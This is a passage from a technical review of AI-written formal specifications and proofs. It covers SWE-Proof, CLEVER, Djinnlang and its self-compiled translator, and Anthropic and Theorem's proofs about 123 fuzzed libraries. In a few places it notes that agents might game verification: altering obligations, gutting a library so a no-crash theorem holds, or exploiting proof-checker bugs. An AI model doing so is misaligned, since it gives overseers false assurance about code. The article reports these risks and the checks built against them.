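With a correct formal specification, Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of the issues on average. Part of the gain comes from knowing where to edit, because a specification shows which functions matter. Going by the table, the specification added 6.9 points beyond what the locations alone provided. But in four repeated runs with Nagini, the agent resolved 92.3% of issues when given only the locations and about 96% when given the specification, so the specification's own contribution may be nearer to 4 points.

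The gain also doesn't show that the specification has to be formal. Structured English did at least as well on the hidden tests, probably because the agent can learn what the correct fix does from either document. Ma and colleagues argue that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. Under stricter standards, the success rate with English fell from 97.8% to 80.0%, while the formal versions lost only 0.9 points on average. But the English patches had to survive a search for counterexamples, while the formal ones needed a proof and a panel's agreement that the patch matched the proved code. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that nobody ran the counterexample search on the formal group's patches. A proof covers every input, so the formal patches may well be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

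Writing its own specification did not help the agent, and with Nagini it more than doubled the text the agent had to read. The order of work may explain the lack of benefit. In about three quarters of the attempts that required both a patch and a verified model, Opus 4.8 edited the repository before it had a verified model, so the specification mostly recorded a decision the agent had already made.

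Supplying a specification does not always help either. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on 242 issues from SWE-bench Pro, where the correct patches are about ten times as large. Opus 4.8 resolved 61.2% of the issues unaided and 55.8% to 59.9% with a formal specification. They suggest that the specification drew the agent's attention to the central behaviour and away from the many other places that needed changes.

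### What the model's specifications leave out

Two experiments measured the quality of specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote. In the first, it wrote a specification and a small program that met it, but no patch. Panels of three auditors accepted 56% of these specifications on average, from 46% for Nagini to 61% for Lean. In the second, it wrote a specification together with a patch, and auditors judged the specification without seeing the patch or its test results. They rejected 92% of the specifications whose patches failed the hidden tests, and 51% of those whose patches passed.

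In the Nagini runs, 2.1% of patches failed when the specification had passed the audit, compared with 22.3% when it had not. This does not prove that bad specifications lead to bad patches, because hard issues could cause both kinds of failure, but it does make a failed audit a useful warning. In the specification-only experiment, however, the auditors could consult the correct fix, which nobody has for a new bug.

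The agent had more trouble writing faithful specifications than proving that its programs met them. With Nagini, its programs met their own specifications in at least 499 of 500 attempts in every run. But the auditors found a lack of faithfulness in 42.5% of cases, by far the most common fault. This usually meant that the specification left out part of the behaviour the issue required. About 13% of the specifications required something that correct code would violate. The auditors seldom found false axioms, preconditions that excluded legitimate inputs, or specifications that allowed buggy code in the functions they described.

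In another Django issue, a date field crashed when a visitor entered an enormous year such as 1234567821345678. Existing code already handled ordinary invalid dates by returning the visitor's numbers as text. Opus 4.8 extended that code to cover the crash and wrote a specification with two outcomes, a valid date and a fallback. It proved its model correct on the first attempt, and the crash stopped. But its patch failed the hidden tests because it returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The maintainers' fix returns "0-0-0" for an enormous year so that the form will reject it.

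The specification could not expose the mistake because it did not include the returned text. In a separate run, where Opus 4.8 was asked only for a specification, it merged the two kinds of invalid date again. Requiring a specification to determine every output would not have helped, since this one determined every output of its simplified function. In one run of 500 attempts, 69 ended like the first, with a valid proof and a patch that failed.

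Sometimes the hidden tests check a requirement that the issue doesn't state. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function could return a probability threshold above 1, and suggested capping thresholds at 1. The maintainers instead made the first threshold infinite, and the hidden tests check for infinity, which nobody could derive from the report. Ma and colleagues kept such issues and included the answer in the supplied specification. This affected between 11 and 37 of the 500 specifications, depending on the verifier.

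The results also vary from run to run. With Nagini, Opus 4.8 wrote an acceptable specification in all four runs for 24% of the issues, in none for 28%, and in some but not all for 49%.

### Why small exercises look solved

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming exercises, seems to show the opposite. Each exercise has an English description and a human-written specification in Lean. A model has to write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the human one, write the program, and prove the program correct. When CLEVER appeared in 2025, the best systems completed one of the exercises.

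Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with newer agents. Over three runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote at least one arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the exercises. In the two runs that covered every exercise, the figures were 91% and 97.5%. But Claude Code proved equivalence with the human specification for only 41.6%.

Most of the gap came from errors in the human specifications. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all 80 findings. A common error was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy the second version on an empty list. In 13 other exercises, the human specification was sound, but Claude had chosen another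 defensible reading of the English.

CLEVER's 98.8% and SWE-Proof's 56% therefore measure different things. For CLEVER, a specification was valid if Claude judged it a reasonable reading of the description, and Sosso and colleagues then inspected those judgments. SWE-Proof's auditors had the correct fix and could run code against the specification. They rejected any specification that left required behaviour unspecified, even if the issue was vague about it.

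The tasks also differ, since a CLEVER exercise describes one self-contained function and a bug report describes a symptom somewhere in a large repository. SWE-Proof's results suggest that size explains only part of the gap in results. With Nagini, 32% of specifications passed when the correct fix touched several files and 52.5% when it touched one. Even for issues a developer could fix within 15 minutes, only 59% passed. The rest of the gap probably comes from the stricter audit and from requirements the reports leave out. The model is unlikely to be the cause, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6.

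### Measuring a specification's strength

Proving that a program meets a specification is a poor test of the specification. In CLEVER, Claude and GPT-5.4 each proved programs correct against more than 30 of the flawed human specifications, usually because the flaw made the specification too weak.

Comparing two specifications works better, but it can also mislead. CLEVER counts specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

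(∀x P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x Q(f, x)).

If no program can satisfy P or Q, both are false for every program f, so they are equivalent even if P is about sorting and Q is about dates. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring, for each specification, a program that provably meets it, which would show that both can be satisfied.

If a specification's preconditions contradict each other, no input can satisfy them, so every program meets the specification. SWE-Proof checks for this by inserting a false assertion just before the reference program returns. If the program still verifies, the proof covers no real execution.

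*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents COINS, a method that applies a specification to individual cases in Rocq instead of comparing whole specifications. For a sorting specification, a model would have to prove that 1, 2, 3 is an acceptable output for 3, 1, 2. It would then look for a proof that a wrong output, such as 1, 1, 2, is also acceptable. If the specification leaves out the permutation clause, such a proof exists, and finding it shows that the specification is too weak. For each exercise, COINS uses about 756 correct cases and ten wrong ones taken from deliberately damaged programs.

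The best of six models from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed on only 28% of 164 exercises. But when Yang and colleagues tested specifications written by experts, the best model could prove all the correct cases for only 30%. The low score therefore probably reflects weak proving more than weak specifications. A successful proof is more informative than a failed one, because if a model proves that a specification accepts a wrong output, the specification is wrong.

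Random testing takes fewer resources than having agents compare specifications, but it seems to miss more problems. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 18 of CLEVER's specifications through random testing, whereas they found 80 by having agents compare specifications. They recommend using both methods and resolving ambiguities in the English before anyone writes the formal version.

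### Where the guarantee rests on judgment

SWE-Proof's central claim is that if an implementation verifies, an equivalent Python patch will resolve the issue. Ma and colleagues state that this claim is not proven, because three steps in the argument for it depend on tests and auditors.

**From intent to specification.** Parnas pointed out that no proof can show that a specification matches what people intended. BenchProofer used the issue, the hidden tests and the maintainers' patch as evidence of intent. A team writing new software would have no such patch and perhaps no tests, so it would depend much more on people reading the specification.

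Ma and colleagues ran the unchanged functions about 25.7 million times across the two benchmarks and found no violation in any accepted specification, but a rare input could still break an axiom. This risk matters more with some verifiers than others. For the 500 issues, Nagini needed 264 axioms and Velvet needed 80, while the paper's main count for Lean is 3. Lean needs fewer because it can usually define the unchanged function outright or prove the theorem for every possible version of it.

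**From verified code to Python patch.** Auditors compare the verified code with the Python patch step by step. Each step in the verified code must be identical to the patch's, replace a Python type with one the verifier can handle, or call a function that an axiom describes. For patches that the evaluated agents wrote, three language models voted on whether the patch matched the verified code, and they accepted more than 99% of those that reached them. The comparison runs provide further evidence, but an agent must first translate Lean and Velvet code into Python. Ma and colleagues consider this translation the weakest part of the guarantee.

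## Djinnlang: people write only specifications, a model writes code and proofs

In SWE-Proof, specifications often left out behaviour that people wanted, and the code that passed the verifier was usually not the code that ran. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, Harvard, September 2026) describes a programming language that addresses both problems. Its tools reject any specification that allows two different outputs for the same input, and they compile the verified code itself. The programmer writes only the specification, and a language model writes all the executable code and the proofs.

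### Two constraints and three proofs

Consider a function called max that returns the largest number r in a list. Its specification in Djinnlang has a precondition, that the list contains at least one number, and two constraints:

- r is in the list.
- For every x in the list, x ≤ r.

Neither constraint describes how to find r. A translator called djinnc, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, converts the specification into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It also writes a file of empty stubs for the model to fill in. For max, the model has to write the code and prove three things:

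- **Existence:** for every list with at least one number, some r satisfies the constraints.
- **Uniqueness:** no list has two different values of r that satisfy them.
- **Correctness:** the code returns an r that satisfies them.

Let pre(x) mean that input x meets the precondition, and let q(x, o) mean that output o satisfies the constraints for x. The existence condition is

∀x (pre(x) ⇒ ∃o q(x, o)),

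and the uniqueness condition is

∀x, o₁, o₂ (pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂).

For max, the uniqueness proof is short. Suppose o₁ and o₂ both satisfy the constraints. Since o₁ is in the list and nothing in the list is larger than o₂, o₁ ≤ o₂. The same argument with the two swapped gives o₂ ≤ o₁, so they are equal. Without the first constraint, the list 3, 1, 2 would have 3, 10 and 1,000 as acceptable answers, and uniqueness would be impossible to prove. The existence proof would fail without the precondition, because no r is in an empty list.

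Once the model has completed all three proofs, nobody needs to read the code to know what it computes. The code returns an output that satisfies the constraints, and there is only one such output, so the specification determines the answer for every valid input. Another model could write a different program, and it would return the same numbers.

A proof of correctness alone does not give this assurance. A program verified against the sorting specification that lacks the permutation clause might not sort, and someone would have to read or run it to find out. Djinnlang would reject that specification because it allows both 1, 2, 3 and the empty list as outputs for the input 3, 1, 2.

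Dafny already used the uniqueness condition on a small scale. *Compiling Hilbert's ε operator* (Leino, 2015) describes a Dafny expression that picks a value with a given property. Dafny compiles the expression only if it can prove that the result is unique. Without this rule, the verifier could assume that picking an element from A ∪ B and from B ∪ A gives the same result, because the sets are equal, while the running program picked two different elements. The compiled program finds the value by trying candidates one at a time (0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on for integers), which would be far too slow for sorting a long list. In Djinnlang, the model writes a proper algorithm instead.

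The model works as a coding agent that edits the stubs, runs the verifier, reads the errors and tries again. Kestrel's developers had to choose the refinement steps themselves, but here the agent chooses its own approach and only the finished proofs matter. Before each check, djinnc retranslates the specification, confirms that the agent has not altered any obligation, and searches for Dafny commands that would let a statement pass without proof.

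### Programming with constraints

Djinnlang looks like an ordinary programming language, but the lines of a function are all true at once instead of running in order. An equals sign states that two things are equal, so a programmer can define a function as the inverse of another. For example, inttostring turns the number 407 into the text "407". To define stringtoint, which does the reverse, the programmer mainly has to state that inttostring(r) equals the input, where r is the result, and doesn't have to explain how to read digits.

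A programmer can also define a relation, which may allow several outputs, and narrow it down later. The sorting specification starts with a relation that links a list to all its permutations, then requires the result to be in ascending order. The rules of Sudoku are another relation. The solver does not have to compare all 6,561 pairs of cells, even though the rules look like a loop that does.

The familiar syntax can be misleading. An "if" without an "else" leaves the output open when the condition is false, rather than meaning "otherwise do nothing", and this often makes the specification ambiguous. Actions such as printing have to happen in order, so Djinnlang has a separate construct for them. It can't yet describe programs in which several processes share data.

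### Three programs and two models

Henniger and colleagues tested the language on three programs. The first solves Sudoku puzzles. The second compresses data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, and must use as few pieces as possible. The third is a virtual machine that runs programs written in a small language. Language models drafted all three specifications, and the researchers checked them.

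Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each implemented every specification. Both completed all 256 obligations in a single run, though they could retry after errors during it. Each agent then had one round to make its programs faster while keeping the proofs valid. The table gives the number of lines before and after that round.

| Program | Specification | Model | Code | Proof |
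|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 70 | Claude | 303 → 448 | 929 → 1,274 |
| | | GPT | 76 → 197 | 348 → 468 |
| Compression | 81 | Claude | 448 → 545 | 2,339 → 2,585 |
| | | GPT | 72 → 210 | 206 → 356 |
| Virtual machine | 166 | Claude | 257 → 1,440 | 655 → 2,564 |
| | | GPT | 187 → 359 | 395 → 514 |

GPT took 33 minutes and about $47 in total, while Claude took 21 hours and about $1,026. The costs are estimates from list prices, because the group used subscriptions. They are not fully comparable, since most of Claude's cost came from storing text for reuse, which Codex's logs do not record. But Claude also wrote 17 times as many tokens, so it did much more work.

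That work produced much faster programs, as these running times in seconds show:

| Task | Claude, first version | Claude, optimised | GPT, first version | GPT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.65 | 0.13 | over 900 | 47.84 |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.91 | 0.63 | crashed | 25.63 |
| A billion steps of the virtual machine | 76.9 | 18.5 | 211.7 | 189.3 |

On all eight timed tasks, Claude's optimised programs were between 9 and 370 times as fast as GPT's. Each model had only one run per program and chose how long to spend on it, so GPT might have caught up if it had worked longer.

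### A translator generated from its own specification

The largest program the group generated was djinnc itself. Its specification has 4,088 lines, from which djinnc derives 2,106 obligations. GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof to meet them. This took several days and 1.4 billion tokens, which would have cost about $1,950 at list prices.

The group had a model write a temporary translator in Python to translate the specification of djinnc, the permanent translator, and checked its output by hand. A second model filled in the stubs. The finished djinnc then translated its own specification, produced obligations identical byte for byte to the temporary translator's, and ran the check on its own proofs.

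This agreement is good evidence that the two translators treat this specification the same way, but it would not reveal a mistake they share. If the Python version had misread part of the specification, Dafny would have verified djinnc against the misreading, and djinnc could have inherited it. The guarantee therefore still depends partly on the group's manual check. GPT-6 Astra wrote djinnc, which now determines what the model has to prove about later programs. This makes djinnc close to self-written code, and a mistake in it could affect everything people compile with it.

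### How much writing a specification saves

The specification of djinnc is 87% as long as its code, so writing the specification instead of the code saved few lines. This is partly because the group repeated many requirements on purpose and did not try to be brief.

For the smaller programs, writing specifications instead of code saved more lines when the code was faster. GPT's first versions had 335 lines of code in total, hardly more than the 317 lines of specification, and its compressor was shorter than the specification for it. Claude's optimised versions had 2,433 lines. This fits the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's prediction in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* that specifications will save the most where programmers care most about speed, because a specification can leave out the clever optimisations that the code needs.

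Djinnlang saves much more work on proofs. To get the same guarantee for a handwritten translator, a team would have to write tens of thousands of lines of proof or have a model write them. Djinnlang may take about as much writing as ordinary programming, but the programmer gets a verified program.

The researchers wrote even less for the three benchmark programs because models drafted the specifications. They still had to read 317 lines closely enough to find mistakes, and they do not report how long this took or what they found. This checking may be demanding, since models often left out required behaviour when they wrote specifications from bug reports.

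In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez argues that specifications were never meant to save time, because one precise enough to produce a working program turns into code. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI project with a prose specification meant for coding agents. The specification includes database fields, formulas and pseudocode, and is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even after fixes it made no progress when asked to create an empty repository.

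The length of djinnc's specification supports Gonzalez's point that precision takes work. But a precise specification still differs from code. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne explains that a specification describes a set of possible programs, and code is one member of that set. A Djinnlang specification allows only one output per input, but the same Sudoku specification still describes both a solver that takes 0.13 seconds and one that takes 48 seconds.

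Henniger and colleagues nevertheless accept much of Gonzalez's conclusion. They write that the difference between a specification language and a programming language becomes "essentially meaningless". This is close to Parnas's view that automatic programming just means using a higher-level language. Unlike their Sudoku specification, their specification of the virtual machine comes close to describing an algorithm, since it defines what happens at each step.

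### Whether errors only move into the specification

Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that people who write specifications instead of code will put bugs in the specifications, but they argue that the verifier will catch many of them before the program runs. When two constraints contradict each other, no output can satisfy both, so the existence proof fails. When a missing constraint leaves several outputs possible, the uniqueness proof fails. They therefore advise programmers to state the same requirement in several ways, which is the opposite of the usual advice about code.

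One of their examples is the part of inttostring that prints a whole number i. Counting positions from the right, starting with k = 0, each digit must equal

⌊i / 10ᵏ⌋ mod 10.

Suppose the programmer types 100 instead of 10 at the end. For 407, the middle "digit" would then be 40. The character 40 places after "0" in the standard character table is "X", so the program would have to print "4X7". The specification would still be consistent and allow only one output, so it would pass both checks. But the group's version has an extra line requiring every character to be at most "9". That line contradicts the faulty one, so the verifier exposes the mistake.

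The checks also found four bugs in the group's draft of a larger specification, the one for djinnc. Each bug made an obligation impossible to prove. After the group fixed them, GPT-6 Astra generated the whole translator on its first attempt. These four bugs don't show what share of mistakes the checks find.

Omissions seem to be common in Dafny specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) applied the uniqueness condition to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and only 587 had a specification that allows a single output. One method is supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes the verifier. The share of specifications with a single output was 77% in one benchmark and 11% in the other, so the overall figure is weak evidence about Dafny programs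 in general.

People can easily overlook such gaps. In the benchmark with the better specifications, 19 of the specifications that human annotators had judged to capture their tasks allow more than one output, and Djinnlang would have rejected all of them.

Neither condition catches a specification that is complete and consistent but wrong. Silva and colleagues found one that allows only one output, which is not the output the task describes. The simplest version of stringtoint could have a similar problem, because it returns 0 for any text that inttostring could not have produced, such as "12" with a space in front. The uniqueness condition forces the programmer to decide what should happen to such text, but the programmer can still decide badly.

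A proof attempt can also run out of time, and then the programmer cannot tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is hard or the model is too weak. This did not happen with any of the group's four programs, but a quicker check could help if it does. The LeetProof system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) takes a test case and searches for a second output that the specification also accepts. If it finds one, the programmer can see what the specification is missing, although a failed search does not prove that no such output exists.

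### Regenerating code instead of maintaining it

Because a Djinnlang specification determines every output, a team can delete the generated code and have a newer model write it again. Chlipala compares this kind of workflow to SQL, where companies save their database queries but not the plans that the database software generates to run them. He thinks a specification is precise enough for this when its author would accept any program that satisfies it, even one written by the company's biggest competitor.

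Unlike Henniger's group, Chlipala thinks good specifications often leave some outputs open. If an SQL query doesn't mention order, the database can return the rows in whichever order is fastest. A Djinnlang programmer would have to choose an order, and the program might then waste time sorting. Similarly, some Sudoku puzzles have several solutions, so the Sudoku specification has to require the one that comes first when the grids are listed in numerical order. Henniger and colleagues are considering exceptions for details such as the exact wording of error messages.

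Regenerating code is still expensive. Claude took more than six hours, at an estimated cost of $236, to produce its first version of the compressor from 81 lines of specification. Because of this expense, djinnc does not overwrite a model's finished work unless the user tells it to. The group especially recommends Djinnlang for programs that people write once and depend on for a long time, which would also need regenerating least often.

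### What the proofs leave out

Djinnlang programmers cannot yet specify how fast a program must be. Three of GPT's first programs for the timed tasks did not finish within 15 minutes. Its first compressor crashed on all three test files because it ran out of stack, the memory that keeps track of nested function calls. The compressor's proof was still valid because it covers the result of the calculation but not a real computer's memory limits. A verified program could also be fast on most inputs and extremely slow on a few, which an attacker could use to overload a server. Both Chlipala and Henniger's group want future specifications to include performance requirements.

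Running time can also reveal secrets. Suppose a function compares a guess with a password and returns "yes" or "no". One program might check every character, while another stops at the first difference. The second takes slightly longer when more of the first characters are right, so an attacker could work out the password one character at a time. Both programs satisfy the same specification. Fiat Cryptography's generator guards against such leaks, but Djinnlang has no way to require this protection. Henniger and colleagues expect the most timing-sensitive cryptographic code to remain unsuitable for languages like Djinnlang.

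The guarantee also depends on Dafny. Unlike a proof assistant, Dafny passes proof obligations to the automatic solver Z3 and accepts its answers without checking them. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, point out that nobody had proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that both had contained bugs that undermined their guarantees. A bug in the verifier could let a wrong program pass, and a bug in the compiler could make a correct program misbehave. Programmers sometimes notice such faults when they read the code, but Djinnlang's users have little reason to read it. To show that Dafny's tools could be more trustworthy, Nezamabadi and colleagues built a compiler and a generator of proof obligations for part of the language, and proved both correct.

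## Claude's proofs for 123 libraries: verifying code after it is written

Djinnlang programmers write a specification before any code exists. Most software in use today has no formal specification and was not written to be verified. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries of this kind. Claude wrote the proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), it also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

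### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes, passes it to a library function, and fails if something crashes. A fuzzer runs the test millions of times on random or slightly altered inputs.

Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a limit. If B is the compiled test program, including the library code it uses, the theorem is

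∀x (size(x) < 64 MB ⇒ B exits normally on input x).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory reserved for data) and no failed assertion. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has over 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them.

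Fuzz tests avoid much of the difficulty of writing faithful specifications, because nearly everyone agrees that a library should not crash. Some tests check more than that. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input, the theorem covers that assertion too.

The theorem is about machine instructions for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. A mathematical model defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and how Linux responds to the program's system calls. Because the proof covers the compiled program, nobody has to trust the C compiler. If the compiler introduced a crash, the theorem about its output would be false. Claude wrote each proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks every step, accepted it.

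### A proof attempt that finds a bug

A small invented example shows what happens when the code is wrong. This C code copies its input into a new block of memory:

```c
uint16_t n = size;              // keeps only the last 16 bits
char *copy = malloc(n);         // reserves n bytes
for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
    copy[i] = data[i];
```

The programmer stored the length in a 16-bit number, which can't hold anything above 65,535. Assume that the request for memory succeeds. To show that every write stays inside the new block, the prover needs i < n each time round the loop. The loop guarantees only that i < size, and n is size mod 65,536, so the prover has to show that

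i < size ⇒ i < size mod 65,536.

This is true for every input shorter than 65,536 bytes. At exactly 65,536 bytes, n is 0, and the first write falls outside the block. A fuzzer that tries only short inputs would never find this bug, but the proof can't be completed without dealing with it.

A proof can get stuck because the code is wrong or because the prover missed an argument. Here the failed step points to a counterexample, and running the program on a 65,536-byte file would confirm the bug. Claude could then change the type of n so that it holds the full length, recompile the program and prove the theorem about the new version. With n equal to size, the obligation follows directly from the loop condition.

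Claude could also make the theorem true by changing the library to stop immediately on every input, because it would then never crash. A sorting specification that accepts an empty list has the same weakness. Someone therefore has to review the patches or test that the library still works. Proofs about unmodified libraries don't have this problem.

### Bugs, proof size and cost

Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Some were security holes, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and others were logic errors. These findings are useful even to someone who doubts the proofs, because anyone can check a bug by running the program on the input that triggers it.

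The proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq. For one JSON parser, Claude wrote some 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio is high partly because the proof covers the compiled program, which is much longer than the source and includes the C library functions it calls. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project's total at a billion lines, perhaps because he counted work left out of the final proofs.

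These line counts greatly exaggerate how much human work Claude replaced. Theorem estimates elsewhere that experts in well-known projects verified about 2,558 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, one person could verify the JSON parser in about eight weeks, though proofs about machine code could take longer. An expert would write a far shorter proof than Claude's, which can be long and repetitive because no person has to read it.

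The project took a few weeks. Checking such proofs also takes computing power. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, describes an attempt to check 13 million lines of Lean that Claude had written to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, but the check succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The library proofs are about 14 times as long in total, but outsiders can check them one program at a time.

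### What the no-crash theorem leaves out

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests call the libraries. The libraries could still crash in a function that no test calls, or on an input larger than 64 MB. If the programmer in the example had used a 32-bit number for the length, the bug would appear only at 4 GB, and the theorem would be true despite it.

The model also assumes one thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program that contains all its library code. Two threads that change the same data at once can corrupt it, and these proofs don't rule that out. They also don't cover libraries loaded while the program is running, or faulty hardware.

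Most PCs and servers use x86 processors instead of RISC-V. A proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence about the C code, but a compiler might still introduce a bug in the x86 version. Such proofs may not be limited to RISC-V for long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about the complete run of an x86 program on Linux, which two security companies published eight days after Anthropic's report. Leip says x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

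A program can also exit normally but give the wrong answer, which matters more to most users. A JSON parser that reads every number as 7 would satisfy the theorem unless its fuzz test checked the numbers.

Even so, the result is strong evidence that people can get proofs about code that wasn't written with proofs in mind. Rice's theorem left open how often a prover would have to give up on real code. The 239 successes don't settle this by themselves, because Claude could not prove some other programs safe. Anthropic is publishing specifications for those programs, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

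### A Python interpreter with a proof

In the same project, Claude also wrote a new program in Rust, an interpreter for part of the Python language. Claude used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of what Python programs mean. This is a much stronger result than proving the absence of crashes, because it covers the interpreter's output.

The formal description itself could be wrong, so the group ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the program most people use to run Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 mismatches all came from known edge cases.

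The group also planted seven bugs to test how well each method finds mistakes. Random testing missed five, and the proof missed none. The sample is small, and the proof's perfect score is unsurprising because a sound verifier must reject any behaviour the specification forbids. The five misses are more informative because they suggest that agreement on a huge number of random programs can leave serious gaps.

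Testing can catch mistakes that the proof can't. If the formal description had used C's rule for dividing negative integers instead of Python's, an interpreter that followed it would have passed verification, but comparing the interpreter's output with CPython's would have exposed the mistake.

Claude proved stronger theorems about the interpreter and the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format because someone could say exactly what their output should be. For the kernel code, which people wrote, Claude proved that it follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. So the fact that Claude proved more about its own code doesn't mean that code is easier to verify than people's. A program's author, whether a person or a model, can choose a structure that makes the proof easier. Someone verifying an existing library has less freedom, because its users depend on how it already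 behaves.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) worked on the existing Python interpreter instead of writing a new one. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. A second agent reviewed each function. The agents finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

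A theorem about a copy applies to the original only if the copy is accurate, and here that depends on tests and review. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving theorems about the compiled program itself. In a case closer to self-written code, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not establish that the code is correct.

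### lean-zip and lf-lean

Lean-zip, the compression program that agents sped up while keeping its proof valid, began as a translation of the C library zlib. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief architect, recounts that a general-purpose AI converted the library to Lean, got it to pass the test suite and then proved it correct. He wrote that people had not expected this to be possible yet. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), he describes how ten agents built a small programming language called Radix from scratch in one weekend, with 52 proved theorems, in about 7,400 lines of Lean. De Moura did not write any of the code.

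kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested lean-zip by having a Claude agent attack it. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on hearing that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs.

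One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. It trusted the file size written in the archive, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + n, and on a 64-bit machine this sum wraps round at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, it comes to

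(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and accepted far more data than that. This is the same kind of mistake as the 16-bit length in the copying example. A proof about the compiled program would have had to account for the mistake, because the runtime is part of that program. The lean-zip proofs instead assume that the runtime works.

The company Theorem did a larger translation, *lf-lean*, which converted all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations*, including definitions and theorems, from Rocq to Lean. For each statement, a tool called rocq-dove automatically generated a specification requiring the translation to be equivalent to the original. An AI agent then had to supply the translation and prove the equivalence.

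People only had to define equivalence once, but this was harder than it sounds. Two data types A and B match if there are functions to and from such that converting a value and converting it back changes nothing:

from(to(a)) = a and to(from(b)) = b.

This condition would be far too weak for theorems, because any two true statements match in Lean, so "1 = 1" would count as a translation of "this compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also required the corresponding parts of the two statements to match.

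The models translated and proved 1,237 of the 1,276 statements without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The models did best when they worked on one statement at a time and could use results that had already passed the checker. They never succeeded when they tried to handle more than nine dependencies at once.

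The translation turned 6,000 lines of Rocq into 25,000 lines of Lean, with about 215,000 lines of proof. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years of work and reports a 350-fold speed-up. The speed-up depends on the company's own estimate, and the 15 hours don't include building rocq-dove. The textbook was a favourable case because its authors had already written everything in a formal language. Still, people can reuse one definition of equivalence for any number of translations, just as one definition of a normal exit served all 239 fuzz tests, but a translation that meets the definition will also preserve any mistakes in the original.

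### Bugs in the proof checker

A proof checker is a program, so it can contain bugs. A person writing a proof is unlikely to hit one by accident, but an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof is much more likely to, and it may not recognise that the result is false.

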